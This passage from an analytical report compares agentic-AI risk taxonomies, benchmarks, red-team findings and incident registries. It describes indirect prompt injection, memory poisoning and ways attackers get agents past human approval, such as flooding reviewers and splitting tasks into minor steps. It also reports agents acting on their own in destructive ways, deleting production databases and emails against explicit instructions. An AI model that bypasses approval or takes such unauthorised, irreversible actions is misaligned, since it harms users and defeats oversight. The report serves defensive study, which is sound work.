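The disagreement over Replit is more serious than the one over EchoLeak. Two schemes leave the accident out, and the other three classify it as excessive agency, tool misuse or a rogue agent. Each label suggests a different remedy. A company that blames excessive agency will restrict permissions, one that blames tool misuse will add a check on destructive commands, and one that blames a rogue agent may buy software to watch for strange behaviour. Excessive agency was the most useful label judging by the repair, because Replit's main response was to separate development databases from production ones, which limits what an agent can reach.

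*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, an article on risk registers, offers an explanation for this kind of disagreement. Many registers mix up causes, events and impacts. Prompt injection is a cause, an unauthorised action is an event, and a financial loss is an impact. In the Replit case, everyone agrees on the event (an unauthorised deletion) and the impact (a temporary loss of data), but not on the cause. For EchoLeak, the cause is clear, the event would have been a disclosure of private data, and no impact is known.

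Baek and colleagues deal with the problem by allowing several labels for each threat. They record which part of the agent the threat affects, the boundary through which hostile information or authority entered, the security property violated, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested the threat. This works well for EchoLeak but less well for Replit, because nothing hostile crossed a boundary in that case.

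University researchers can leave out accidents too. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) sorts attacks by seven goals, including data theft, fraud and lasting control over the agent, and none of these fits the Replit incident. The paper also assumes that developers do not intentionally give an agent root access, meaning full control, to production servers. Replit's agent had less than root access, but enough to delete a production database. A focus on attackers is therefore weak evidence of commercial bias by itself, since it may reflect the habits of security researchers in general.

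### New risks, finer divisions and new names

Microsoft's seven additions of June 2026 are a good test of whether vendors name risks that the public lists lack, because OWASP had published its Top 10 six months earlier. Compared with that list, the additions are less new than they look:

| Microsoft's addition | Nearest OWASP entry | What Microsoft added |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | ASI01 | Almost the same name and definition |
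| Agentic supply chain compromise | ASI04 | Almost the same name, with more emphasis on plain-language instructions |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | ASI03 and ASI07 | A new name for a combination of the two |
| Session context contamination | ASI06 | A finer division: poisoning that builds up within one session |
| MCP or plugin abuse | ASI02 and ASI04 | A finer division: one family of protocols |
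| Computer-use agent visual attack | ASI01 | A finer division, plus tricks with the layout of a screen |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | None in the agentic Top 10 | A known risk, extended to agents |

The last one comes closest to being new, but OWASP's older list for language-model applications already included leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Chang and colleagues also had an entry for exposed tool descriptions. Microsoft adds the argument that such leaks are more serious in agents because they save an attacker a lot of trial and error, while a chatbot that reveals its instructions mostly damages its owner's reputation.

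Cisco's entries for goal drift and reward hacking are more substantial. They are new compared with ATLAS and AI 100-2, and they make part of OWASP's vague rogue-agents category specific enough that two analysts might apply it the same way. But OWASP and NIST had both raised the problem before Cisco did.

Much of the rest of Cisco's taxonomy gathers risks from elsewhere. Its entries on extracting a model, or on detecting whose data trained it, correspond to attacks in AI 100-2. "Cost harvesting", in which attackers run up the victim's computing bill, appears under the same name in ATLAS. Such overlap is expected in a framework with "Integrated" in its title, and it saves readers from consulting three documents. But the number of entries in such a collection is a poor measure of how many risks the vendor discovered.

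Microsoft's unfair allocation (the biased scheduling agent) is the clearest case of a vendor naming a risk that all three public lists lack, and it involves no attacker and no security breach. Vendors do sometimes add real risks, but in this comparison the most distinct additions are ways an agent can fail by itself. Their new attack categories mostly subdivide or rename attacks that were already on a public list.

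### A score for sixteen frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure coverage by comparing 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. They work with Crew Scaler, an organisation that was applying for non-profit status.

The team began with an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then prompted a language model to look for threats in each component as an attacker would, and to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. For scoring, the team organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories.

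Each framework received a score for each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. The coverage figure is the share of items with at least a 2:

coverage = (items scored 2 or 3) ÷ 193

OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3% (126 items), but this figure is for a suite of five OWASP documents, not just the Top 10. ATLAS scored 52.8%, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss together with AI 100-2, scored 48.7%. The lowest score was 6.2%, for a set of ethical guidelines from a US defence agency.

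The formula counts indirect coverage the same as a specific mitigation, and most of the credit is for indirect coverage. OWASP scored a 3, the score for a specific mitigation, on only 28 items (14.5%). ATLAS had the second-highest share, at 9.8%. These much lower figures are a better measure of how often the documents include specific steps a developer can take against a threat.

The ranking also depends heavily on the list of threats. Each threat has equal weight, so larger categories affect the score more. Injection has seven threats, while data leakage, trust exploitation and non-determinism (an agent's tendency to behave differently on the same input) have 34 each. Perfect guidance on injection would add less than four percentage points to a framework's score. If the language model had split injection into 34 threats and non-determinism into seven, the same documents would have received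 different scores.

The comparison put NIST at a particular disadvantage because the prompts told the language model to avoid threats that NIST's publications, including AI 100-2, had already covered. This made sense for a submission to NIST, but a list that excludes those threats will make NIST's coverage look incomplete.

The paper's abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but its description of the method mentions only one reviewer of the threats. The paper also reports no second set of scores, so readers can't tell how often another person would have given a 2 where the team gave a 1. Some of the gaps are small enough for this to affect the ranking. ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework by two Amazon Web Services employees, scored 62.2%, only six items behind OWASP, so a few different judgements could have reversed their order.

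Some items are also poorly suited to scoring. All 16 frameworks got the minimum score on five of the 193 items, including "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all category for which a document probably cannot offer a specific mitigation. Nguyen and colleagues state that their threats are plausible but do not necessarily correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities, so a framework could score badly for omitting a threat that never occurs.

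The results contradict the abstract's claim that no framework covers the majority of any category. A framework that covers 65.3% of all the items must cover more than half of the items in at least one category. The category averages confirm this. Covered items score from 2 to 3 and the others score 1, so if a share c of a category's items is covered, the category's average can't exceed 1 + 2c. OWASP averaged 2.16 on identity, so it must cover at least 58% of the items in that category. The figures do support a weaker claim. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged all 16 frameworks, every category fell below 1.6, the level they associate with meaningful coverage by most frameworks.

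The study also can't show whether vendors or public bodies cover more threats, because it includes neither Microsoft's taxonomy nor Cisco's. Its only Cisco entry is a scanner for one protocol that agents use to communicate, which scored low because its purpose is so narrow. The results do suggest that documents written about agents tend to cover more threats to agents than general ethical guidelines do.

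### What "10 out of 10 covered" means

Coverage figures are most misleading when a seller uses them to describe a product. Many firms now publish tables that match their products to OWASP's list. Enkrypt AI, for example, claims that its taxonomy covers all ten agentic risks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches the company's Prisma AIRS platform to several of the ten. The company says that continuous monitoring helps detect and prevent tool misuse and privilege abuse, and that another component can inspect retrieved data and tool descriptions for signs of poisoning. Even if these claims are true, a buyer cannot learn from them what share of attacks the product would stop.

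A risk category usually has to meet only a low standard to be called "covered". *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests agents with a set of sample attacks, states its standard more explicitly than most. It counts an OWASP category as "represented" if the set contains at least one attack of that kind, and states that this does not mean every variant is covered. Even by this standard, it reports that only 11 of 25 categories from two OWASP lists are represented, with three more partly covered.

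A seller who used the same standard without the warning could make a weak product look complete. Suppose each of the ten agentic categories had 15 variants, the number OWASP's severity-scoring project lists under tool misuse, and a product stopped one in each. The seller could report covering 10 out of 10 categories, although the product would stop only 10 of 150 variants, about 7%.

The result of a comparison also depends on which list the vendor chooses. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on a system that screens agents' behaviour, reports how much of three OWASP lists its own risk taxonomy covers. It covers 8 of 10 risks (80%) on the list for language-model applications, 8 of 17 (47%) in the catalogue of agentic threats, and 6 of 10 (60%) on the agentic Top 10. The taxonomy covers excessive agency, from the language-model list, but not rogue agents, from the agentic Top 10, so an accident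 like Replit's could count as covered under one list but not the other.

Errors can also build up when people follow one crosswalk after another. Cisco's goal hijacking category has included jailbreaks since September 2026. Suppose a product blocks only jailbreaks that users type into a chat. Its seller might claim to address Cisco's category, match that category to OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack, and then match OWASP's category to a requirement in another standard. Each match looks reasonable because the names are similar. But the product would not stop an email like the one in EchoLeak, which OWASP uses to illustrate Agent Goal Hijack.

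Crosswalks with published rules are more reliable. Kumar and colleagues assign OWASP codes to the events in their incident registry and record the reason for each assignment. They use the supply-chain code only if a component such as a plugin, model or update was hostile, compromised or tampered with. They mark 36 of their 487 records as outside the list's scope, mostly failures of systems that do not use generative AI. The other 451 records have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 have more than one. At that rate, a test based on five well-chosen incidents could involve all ten categories.

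A crosswalk is also more useful if it runs in both directions, like the one OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* offers between the Top 10 and the AIUC-1 standard. A reader can look up which requirements address a given risk, and can also find requirements that match no risk on the list, which a table that only went from risks to requirements would leave out.

Even a careful crosswalk only compares documents, so it can't show that a control works. To judge how well a product protects an agent, a buyer would need to know which attack variants the vendor tried in each category, how many attempts succeeded, and what the agent had permission to do during the tests.

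## What tests and red-team exercises show about the categories

A successful test proves that a failure is possible in one system, under conditions the testers chose. It does not show that the failure is common. The yearly damage from an attack is roughly

attempts per year × share that succeed × damage per success

and a red team mainly measures the middle term. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time but criminals try it ten times a year, while another succeeds 1% of the time and they try it 10,000 times. The first produces eight successes a year and the second produces 100, yet a red-team report would probably put the first at the top.

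Tests can still help settle which categories belong in a taxonomy. A failure that testers can produce on demand belongs on a list of possible failures. A category starts to look doubtful if skilled testers repeatedly try to produce the failure and can't, although another attacker might have succeeded.

### Microsoft's year of red teaming

In the year of testing behind Microsoft's 2026 revision, its AI Red Team bypassed human approval "at very high frequency", more consistently than it exploited any other failure. Microsoft describes several weaknesses in approval steps. People who receive too many requests start to approve them without much thought. Some agents decide when to ask for approval, so an attacker who influences the agent can influence whether it asks. An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that each look too minor to need a review.

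To address these weaknesses, Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to determine when an agent must ask for approval. The request should be based on the tool calls the agent is about to make, because a manipulated agent may describe its plans misleadingly. Microsoft also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo.

In several exercises, an attack that began with an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone started the agent. EchoLeak worked in much the same way, so it was probably not an isolated case.

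Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way into an agent. The team also frequently observed memory poisoning, which needs only one successful injection, and often combined the two.

Two of the seven failure modes that Microsoft added in 2026 also appear in its findings. Session context contamination, in which early information biases an agent's later reasoning, was highly effective and hard to detect, because most of the systems could not analyse behaviour across a whole session. Capability disclosure was a key step in many of the most damaging attacks, and testers often achieved it just by asking the agent about its own design.

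The announcement contains much less evidence for the other five additions. Microsoft says its experience with agents that operate a computer through its screen justified a separate category, but it reports no results. For supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, it relies on counts of flaws and malicious plugins. It gives no test results for goal hijacking or inter-agent trust escalation. Microsoft says a year of operational data made all seven "compelling enough to include", but outsiders can't check this.

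The testing confirmed approval bypass, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, all of which the 2025 taxonomy listed as existing failures, not novel ones. The announcement gives no comparable findings for the novel failures Microsoft highlighted in 2025, such as agent impersonation. This counts in favour of Microsoft's honesty, because a firm that wanted to emphasise novelty would not have chosen these results.

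Microsoft says that testing falsified some of its predictions, but it doesn't name them. It is unclear what it means by "falsified", since a red team that didn't cause a failure hasn't shown that the failure can't happen. Perhaps some failures were rarer or harder to cause than Microsoft had expected. Publishing these cases would help other testers decide what to drop from their plans.

Microsoft's ranking is hard to interpret because it omits the number of exercises, the success rates and how the team chose its targets. "Very high frequency" could mean that approval failed in most of the agents tested, or in most of the attempts. If the team chose agents that already worried their developers, its results would look worse than those for a typical agent. Red teams also spend most of their time on attacks they expect to work, so a ranking of successful attacks partly reflects which ones they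 tried.

### The counts for MCP software and OpenClaw

Microsoft cites 99 MCP vulnerabilities and 512 in OpenClaw to support its revision, but its announcement gives no source for either count.

The MCP figure would be easier to check because it counts CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, so anyone could repeat the search. But the total depends on which programs count as "MCP-related", a term Microsoft doesn't define. The number of CVEs also rises when more people look for flaws, and MCP became popular in 2025.

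Microsoft attributes the total of 512 problems in OpenClaw only to "a security audit" soon after the launch, without naming the auditor or explaining how serious a problem had to be to count. The one flaw it identifies, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker hijack a web connection and run code on a victim's machine after a single click. This is a serious but conventional software flaw that would be dangerous even in a program without a language model. The total therefore shows that OpenClaw was badly secured, but it gives little support to categories such as goal hijacking or memory poisoning.

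Two of Microsoft's other figures are more useful. Over 1,800 OpenClaw installations were exposing passwords or access keys within the first week, and some of the 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace were credential-stealing programs disguised as trading bots. The plugins show that attackers were already targeting agent users through the supply chain, though Microsoft does not say how many victims there were.

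A smaller count of flaws can be better evidence if each one comes with proof. Dehghantanha cites a study of 11 frameworks for building applications on language models, which found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. The researchers backed them with working attacks.

### What public experiments have covered

Academic experiments are easier to check than Microsoft's. For their September 2026 survey, Baek and colleagues sorted the threats in 66 studies into 32 families. They found that only 22 of the studies had carried out at least one attack on an agent, described it in enough detail, and released something others could inspect, such as code, attack prompts or test cases.

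Sixteen of the 22 studies tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Much less of it covers human oversight, attacks that persist between sessions, or failures of whole systems. Baek and colleagues caution that these gaps describe their selection and not the entire field, because they excluded even good studies that lacked public materials.

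They also examined 11 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that different researchers can run. Ten of these come from studies in the review, so the two sets of evidence overlap heavily. The benchmarks vary in what they test:

- AgentDojo hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return, in simulated settings such as email and banking. Its 629 security cases show whether the agent obeys the attacker, and the benchmark also measures whether the agent can still do its ordinary work.
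- InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, including attempts to steal data.
- AgentHarm contains 110 basic tasks in which a user asks an agent to do something harmful with its tools.
- AgentPoison corrupts an agent's memory or the documents it consults.
- MCPTox uses 45 live MCP servers and 353 real tools to test 1,348 cases of poisoned tool descriptions.
- TAMAS has 300 hostile tasks for groups of agents, and 100 harmless ones for comparison.
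- AgentLAB runs 644 attacks over long interactions. In its memory tests, the attacker plants false memories in one phase and exploits them in a later one.

These academic tests and Microsoft's red-team exercises both show that indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning work against agents. The two sources complement each other because outsiders can inspect the academic tests, and Microsoft's testers attacked deployed systems.

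Human approval was the safeguard that Microsoft's testers defeated most consistently, but none of the 22 studies lists approval bypass among the threats it demonstrated. The review cites a threat model and a general survey for that threat. One likely reason is that a benchmark can easily simulate an inbox, but a realistic test of approval needs people who get tired of clicking "yes". Microsoft has evidence here that the public research in this review lacks, which supports the view that vendors can see some risks first. This finding is also the one that most needs independent confirmation.

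The review's criteria exclude accidents because every qualifying study had to include an attack. Baek and colleagues include reward hacking in their taxonomy and cite two experiments on it, but neither is among the 22 qualifying studies. AgentLAB tests "objective drifting", in which an attacker gradually pushes an agent away from its goal. A positive result would not show that agents drift without an attacker, as Cisco's goal drift category requires.

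### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, but they define success differently. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels. In a model compromise, hostile text changes the model's answer. In an agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. System impact is a verifiable change that is unauthorised, harmful or lasting. For example, if a hidden instruction tells a banking agent to pay a thief, the agent might write that it will make the payment, call the payment tool, or move the money. A bank would care most about whether the money moved, and its payment limits might prevent the transfer even if the agent obeyed.

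In one experiment, researchers intercepted messages between agents and made the agents change their answers in a multiple-choice test. The agents trusted the tampered messages, but no outside system was harmed. Agents that passed work along a chain were particularly vulnerable. Another study, which measured how much personal data leaked between agents, found that chains were among the safer arrangements. These results can both be right because the attackers had different powers and the experiments measured different failures, so neither result justifies a general claim that chains are safe or unsafe.

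Success rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. The best existing attack took over the agent 11% of the time, while the best new attack red teamers developed for the test succeeded 81% of the time. Testing only the existing attacks would have made the agent seem fairly secure.

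The model in that test is long out of date, so neither figure applies to current agents. Later tests are much larger. Baek and colleagues describe a 2025 public red-teaming exercise with 1.8 million attacks on 22 leading models in 44 realistic scenarios. Microsoft's 2026 results show that indirect prompt injection still worked against deployed agents more than a year after NIST's test.

There is less evidence about defences, which only seven of the 22 studies tested. Only two of those seven involved groups of agents. A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers know about it. It may also work by making the agent useless, for example by having it ignore all incoming email. A vendor that claims to protect against a category should therefore report whether the attackers in its tests could adapt to the defence and how well the agent still did its job.

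### ATLAS's labels for evidence

In September 2025, MITRE introduced maturity labels in ATLAS that separate observed attacks from plausible ones. A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in research, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and *realised* if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter report that users can filter the ATLAS matrix by these labels to decide which threats to deal with first.

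ATLAS uses "realised" only when there was a real attacker. "Realised harm" in the Agent Incident Registry requires a real consequence instead, so the Replit deletion meets the registry's definition but not the ATLAS one.

The data file for the 2026.07 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to. Counting techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090 gives the following totals:

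| Systems the technique applies to | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 1 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Generative AI and agents only | 1 | 24 | 4 | 29 |
| Ordinary company systems only ("Enterprise") | 4 | 14 | 20 | 38 |

ATLAS also has agent techniques numbered above this range, such as tool poisoning, so the proportions for the whole matrix may differ. Most of the agent techniques within the range have worked in realistic demonstrations, but attackers have used only 3 of the 15 in real incidents. They have used about half of the ordinary methods, such as phishing and stealing stored passwords. Part of the gap arises because MITRE added most of the agent techniques in September 2025 or later, but the figures also suggest that attackers of AI systems still rely heavily on old methods.

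The three realised agent techniques are closely related: getting a poisoned tool into a victim's supply chain, having the victim's agent use such a tool, and sending data out through an agent's tools. MITRE cites a malicious MCP server that stole users' private data. One such incident could justify all three "realised" labels, because each requires only one example. An incident like this supports the supply-chain category much better than a count of MCP vulnerabilities does.

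Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning are both labelled "demonstrated", but the broader entry for prompt injection is labelled "realised". A reader who checks only the broader entry could conclude that attackers are already using indirect prompt injection.

Some labels are hard to reconcile. MITRE labels "Extract LLM System Prompt" as feasible but a nearly identical entry, for discovering a system prompt, as demonstrated. It labels deepfake phishing as only feasible, although the entry cites cases in which companies lost large sums. MITRE may have excluded those cases because the victims were people and not AI systems, but ordinary phishing also targets people and is labelled as realised.

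The labels also may not reflect private testing. One MITRE entry, labeled "feasible", covers attackers who flood an agent's human reviewers with requests to waste their time. Microsoft's testers used a similar flood to get harmful actions approved. The aims differ, but if MITRE extended the entry to cover approval fatigue, Microsoft's exercises on deployed agents would meet the definition of "demonstrated".

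### Which categories have reproducible tests

The table below compares the evidence for the main categories. "Public tests" means studies or benchmarks in the review by Baek and colleagues whose materials outsiders can at least partly inspect. It does not mean that anyone has successfully repeated them, which can be difficult because an agent may act differently if its memory or a tool's response has changed, and the company behind a model may alter or withdraw it. "None" refers only to the 22 studies and 11 benchmarks in the review.

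| Category | Public tests | Other evidence | What the category mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking by indirect prompt injection | AgentDojo, InjecAgent | Microsoft: most reliable way in; ATLAS: demonstrated | Public tests |
| Memory poisoning | AgentPoison, AgentLAB | Microsoft: high frequency; ATLAS: demonstrated | Public tests |
| Tool misuse | AgentHarm, AgentDojo | ATLAS: demonstrated, and realised for data theft | Public tests |
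| Supply chain | MCPTox, for poisoned tools | ATLAS: realised for poisoned tools | Public tests and real attacks; less on malicious updates |
| Trust between agents | TAMAS and a few other studies | Microsoft: no results given | A small number of public tests |
| Cascading failures | A few studies of errors or hostile prompts that spread between agents | None | A small number of public tests |
| Identity and privilege | One study of cloud-based agents includes privilege escalation | ATLAS: demonstrated for stealing credentials from an agent's settings | Limited tests |
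| Getting round human approval | None | Microsoft: very high frequency | Private tests |
| Capability disclosure | None | Microsoft: key step in many serious attacks; ATLAS: demonstrated | Red-team tests |
| Visual attacks on computer-using agents | None | Microsoft: cites experience, gives no results | Argument and undisclosed tests |
| Goal drift and reward hacking without an attacker | None, because the review required an attack | Two experiments on reward hacking | A few experiments; argument for goal drift |
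| Excessive agency without an attacker | None, for the same reason | The Replit deletion | Incidents and argument |
| People's excessive trust in agents | None | Microsoft: people approve too readily when they receive many requests | Mainly argument |
| Unfair allocation | None; outside the review's scope | None | Argument |

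## What recorded incidents show about the categories

Incident records can show whether a failure has hurt anyone outside a test. They are much worse at showing how often it happens, because they include a failure only if somebody notices it, works out roughly what went wrong and publishes an account. The Agent Incident Registry is a good place to start because Kumar and colleagues explain in detail how they chose and labelled its records.

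### How an event gets into the registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records that cover disclosures from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Each record needs a source that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they had no usable source. A quotation proves only that somebody made the claim, and 30 of the records rely on second-hand reports.

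To be included in the registry, an event also has to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes, biased outputs and jailbreaks that produce only text. The registry therefore offers no evidence about most of the harmful-content categories in Cisco's taxonomy.

Kumar and colleagues give each incident two main labels. The first records whether the event became public as an observed attack or misuse, a failure with no attacker, a responsibly disclosed flaw, or a research demonstration. The second records whether it caused actual harm. They assign the two separately because an observed attack can fail and a demonstration can occasionally hurt someone.

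| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or misuse | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| No-attacker failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

### Why 38% does not measure danger

Overall, 38% of the recorded incidents caused harm, but that share depends almost entirely on how many records of each kind people publish. Disclosures and demonstrations account for 285 of the records and only 5 of the harms, while observed attacks and failures with no attacker account for 202 records and 179 harms.

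The share of records that involve harm depends partly on how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same small proportion causing harm, the registry would have 772 records and 189 harms, and the share would drop to 24% without any agent becoming safer. The high shares in the first two rows don't measure danger either, because people seldom report attacks that failed or accidents that did no damage.

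A single publisher can change the share of recorded events that caused harm. In 336 of the records, a system built on generative AI took the harmful or risky action itself, and 81 of those events (24%) caused realised harm. The independent research site Embrace The Red supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

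The same problem affects comparisons within the registry, so these records can't show that autonomy increases the danger, although it may well do so. Among the 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents, but the two groups contain different mixes of events. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records are observed attacks or failures with no attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of the four kinds of event, and got 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

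Each record also has equal weight, however many people the event affected, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one lost database.

### How much of the harm had no attacker

Failures without an attacker account for 87 of the 184 realised harms, or 47%. Only some of these failures support categories such as excessive agency, because the registry covers more than language-model agents. It includes 44 records of physical autonomous systems that do not use generative AI, and the paper's figures imply that all 44 are no-attacker failures. The system itself acted in 82 of the no-attacker failures, and only 38 of those involved generative AI.

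The 336 records of generative AI agents include 38 failures with no attacker, 34 of which caused harm, and 56 observed attacks or misuses, 44 of which caused harm. On this narrower count, accidents make up 42% of the realised harm. That is still a large share, yet MITRE ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy leave accidents out, and Cisco gave them their own objective only in September 2026.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a university study, found that an even larger share of harmful incidents involved no attacker. The team collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept the 199 that they could verify and in which the agent's own choice of action caused the harm, leaving out a few that they could not have reproduced without training a model. Of the 199, 72 caused harm in practice, and 62 of those (86%) involved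 no attacker.

The two teams define their groups differently and cover different periods. Kumar and colleagues count cases in which people deliberately misused an agent, while Wang and colleagues put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Adding all ten to the 72 would reduce the accident share to 76%. Both teams rely on public reports, probably many of the same ones, so their agreement that accidents matter is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be. The evidence suggests that accidents cause a substantial part of the recorded harm, but nobody can yet say whether they cause most of it.

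Wang and colleagues also checked the reports against more detailed sources, such as a company's own investigation. They corrected 76 of the 253, usually on a number, a date or the name of a model, and found two that the sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

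### Which categories the incidents support

Kumar and colleagues assign OWASP's ten agentic codes to their records, but they say in their paper that the counts can't support claims about how common or serious a category is. Enkrypt AI nevertheless encourages such claims on the *Agent Incident Registry*, the website that publishes the data, by promising that a claim such as goal hijacking causing most real agent incidents becomes "a query, not an opinion".

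The paper's caution is justified, because some of the rules for assigning codes are much broader than others. A record gets the code for insecure communication between agents only if somebody injected, forged, replayed, intercepted or altered a message in transit. It gets the code for rogue agents if an agent, including one that criminals run on purpose, acted harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope. More events will meet the second rule even if the two risks are equally serious. Also, 175 of the 451 coded records have codes that only the automatic rules assigned.

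The registry can still show that a category includes real cases. OWASP's leaders named no incident for human-agent trust exploitation when they launched the list, and public tests of it are lacking. But Kumar and colleagues found 36 events in which a person acted on an AI system's output, 31 of which caused actual harm. Some of the 36 may not fit OWASP's definition, which requires that the person relied too much on deceptive or incorrect output, but the category now has some evidence from real incidents.

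Wang and colleagues give a clearer breakdown because they assign each incident one main cause. The last column of this table adds the closest category in OWASP's agentic Top 10, although the matches are approximate.

| Main cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in practice | Closest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction, the cause behind prompt injection | 82 | 2 | Goal hijack |
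| Unchecked authority: a high-impact action without the usual confirmation or limit | 27 | 21 | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Goal overreach: the agent left the scope of its task | 27 | 10 | Rogue agents |
| Wrong target: the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 | Tool misuse |
| Instruction disregard: the agent broke an explicit rule | 8 | 7 | Rogue agents |
| Untrusted component, fabrication, failed recovery or manipulation | 30 | 9 | Supply chain, for untrusted components |

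Prompt injection dominates the first column because researchers demonstrate it so often. It accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks they demonstrated on products already on the market, but only 2 of the 72 cases of harm in practice. Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72. For example, one coding agent ran a command that removed the live systems of the website DataTalks.Club. In another case, a user told an assistant built on OpenClaw only to suggest email deletions, but the assistant lost that instruction when it compressed its notes, and it then deleted more than 200 emails.

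Language models assigned these labels, which is a weakness. One of the researchers read 30 incidents and agreed with the labels every time. But when another model labelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first labels, its labels matched on the cause in only 55 and on whether there was an attacker in 66. The finding about accidents is therefore more reliable than the exact counts for each cause.

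Wang and colleagues then tested some of the causes. They built two offline versions of each incident, identical except that one lacked the hazard blamed in the report. In the hazardous version of the Replit accident, the software's test suite used the live database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of those sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions in which the tests used a temporary database. This supports Replit's decision to separate development databases from production ones.

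Across 108 such replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the hazard was absent. The paper's headline figure of 89% of replications reproducing the harm is less informative, because it includes later runs with older models and adjusted versions. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. Even so, outsiders can use the released replications to repeat a test of excessive agency without an attacker, which they could not do with the studies in the review by Baek and colleagues.

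### How far to trust the registry's labels

One person assigned or settled the first set of labels in the Agent Incident Registry. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't show how often two people labelling independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself acted. Among events in which an agent acted, the share with realised harm ranges from 27% to 42%, depending on how they resolve those cases.

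Judgements like these leave room for bias, which matters more because the authors' employer sells agent-security products. The paper mentions a planned corrections process independent of the employer, but that process was not yet running when the team froze the data. The website also classifies every record under Enkrypt AI's own risk taxonomy and requires anyone who wants to reuse the data to contact the company first. The strongest reason to take the registry seriously is that it highlights accidents, which a product for detecting attackers would miss.

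The size of a catalogue also depends on what its compilers include. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index that covers generative AI as well as agents, has more than 7,000 entries, about 14 times as many as the registry.

### OWASP's first ranking with incident data

OWASP used a collection of similar size for the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in early August. That list is older than OWASP's agentic Top 10 and covers language models as components of software. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its automatic classifiers sorted 6,639 of them (86%), and the other 1,075 contained too little detail to classify.

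Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. In 2026 the project gave their vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. Its leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should not override the experience of hundreds of people, but that a large gap between the two should be able to move an entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the full ranking:

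| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

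The practitioner vote and the incident record both supported the rise of excessive agency, but they differed sharply on two other risks. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top by incidents. They ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth by incidents, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026).

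A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a risk can come first overall despite a poor incident record. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 from the vote and another from the incidents, and

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

| Risk | Vote score (invented) | Incident score (invented) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 4 | 76 |
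| Sensitive information disclosure | 75 | 75 | 75 |
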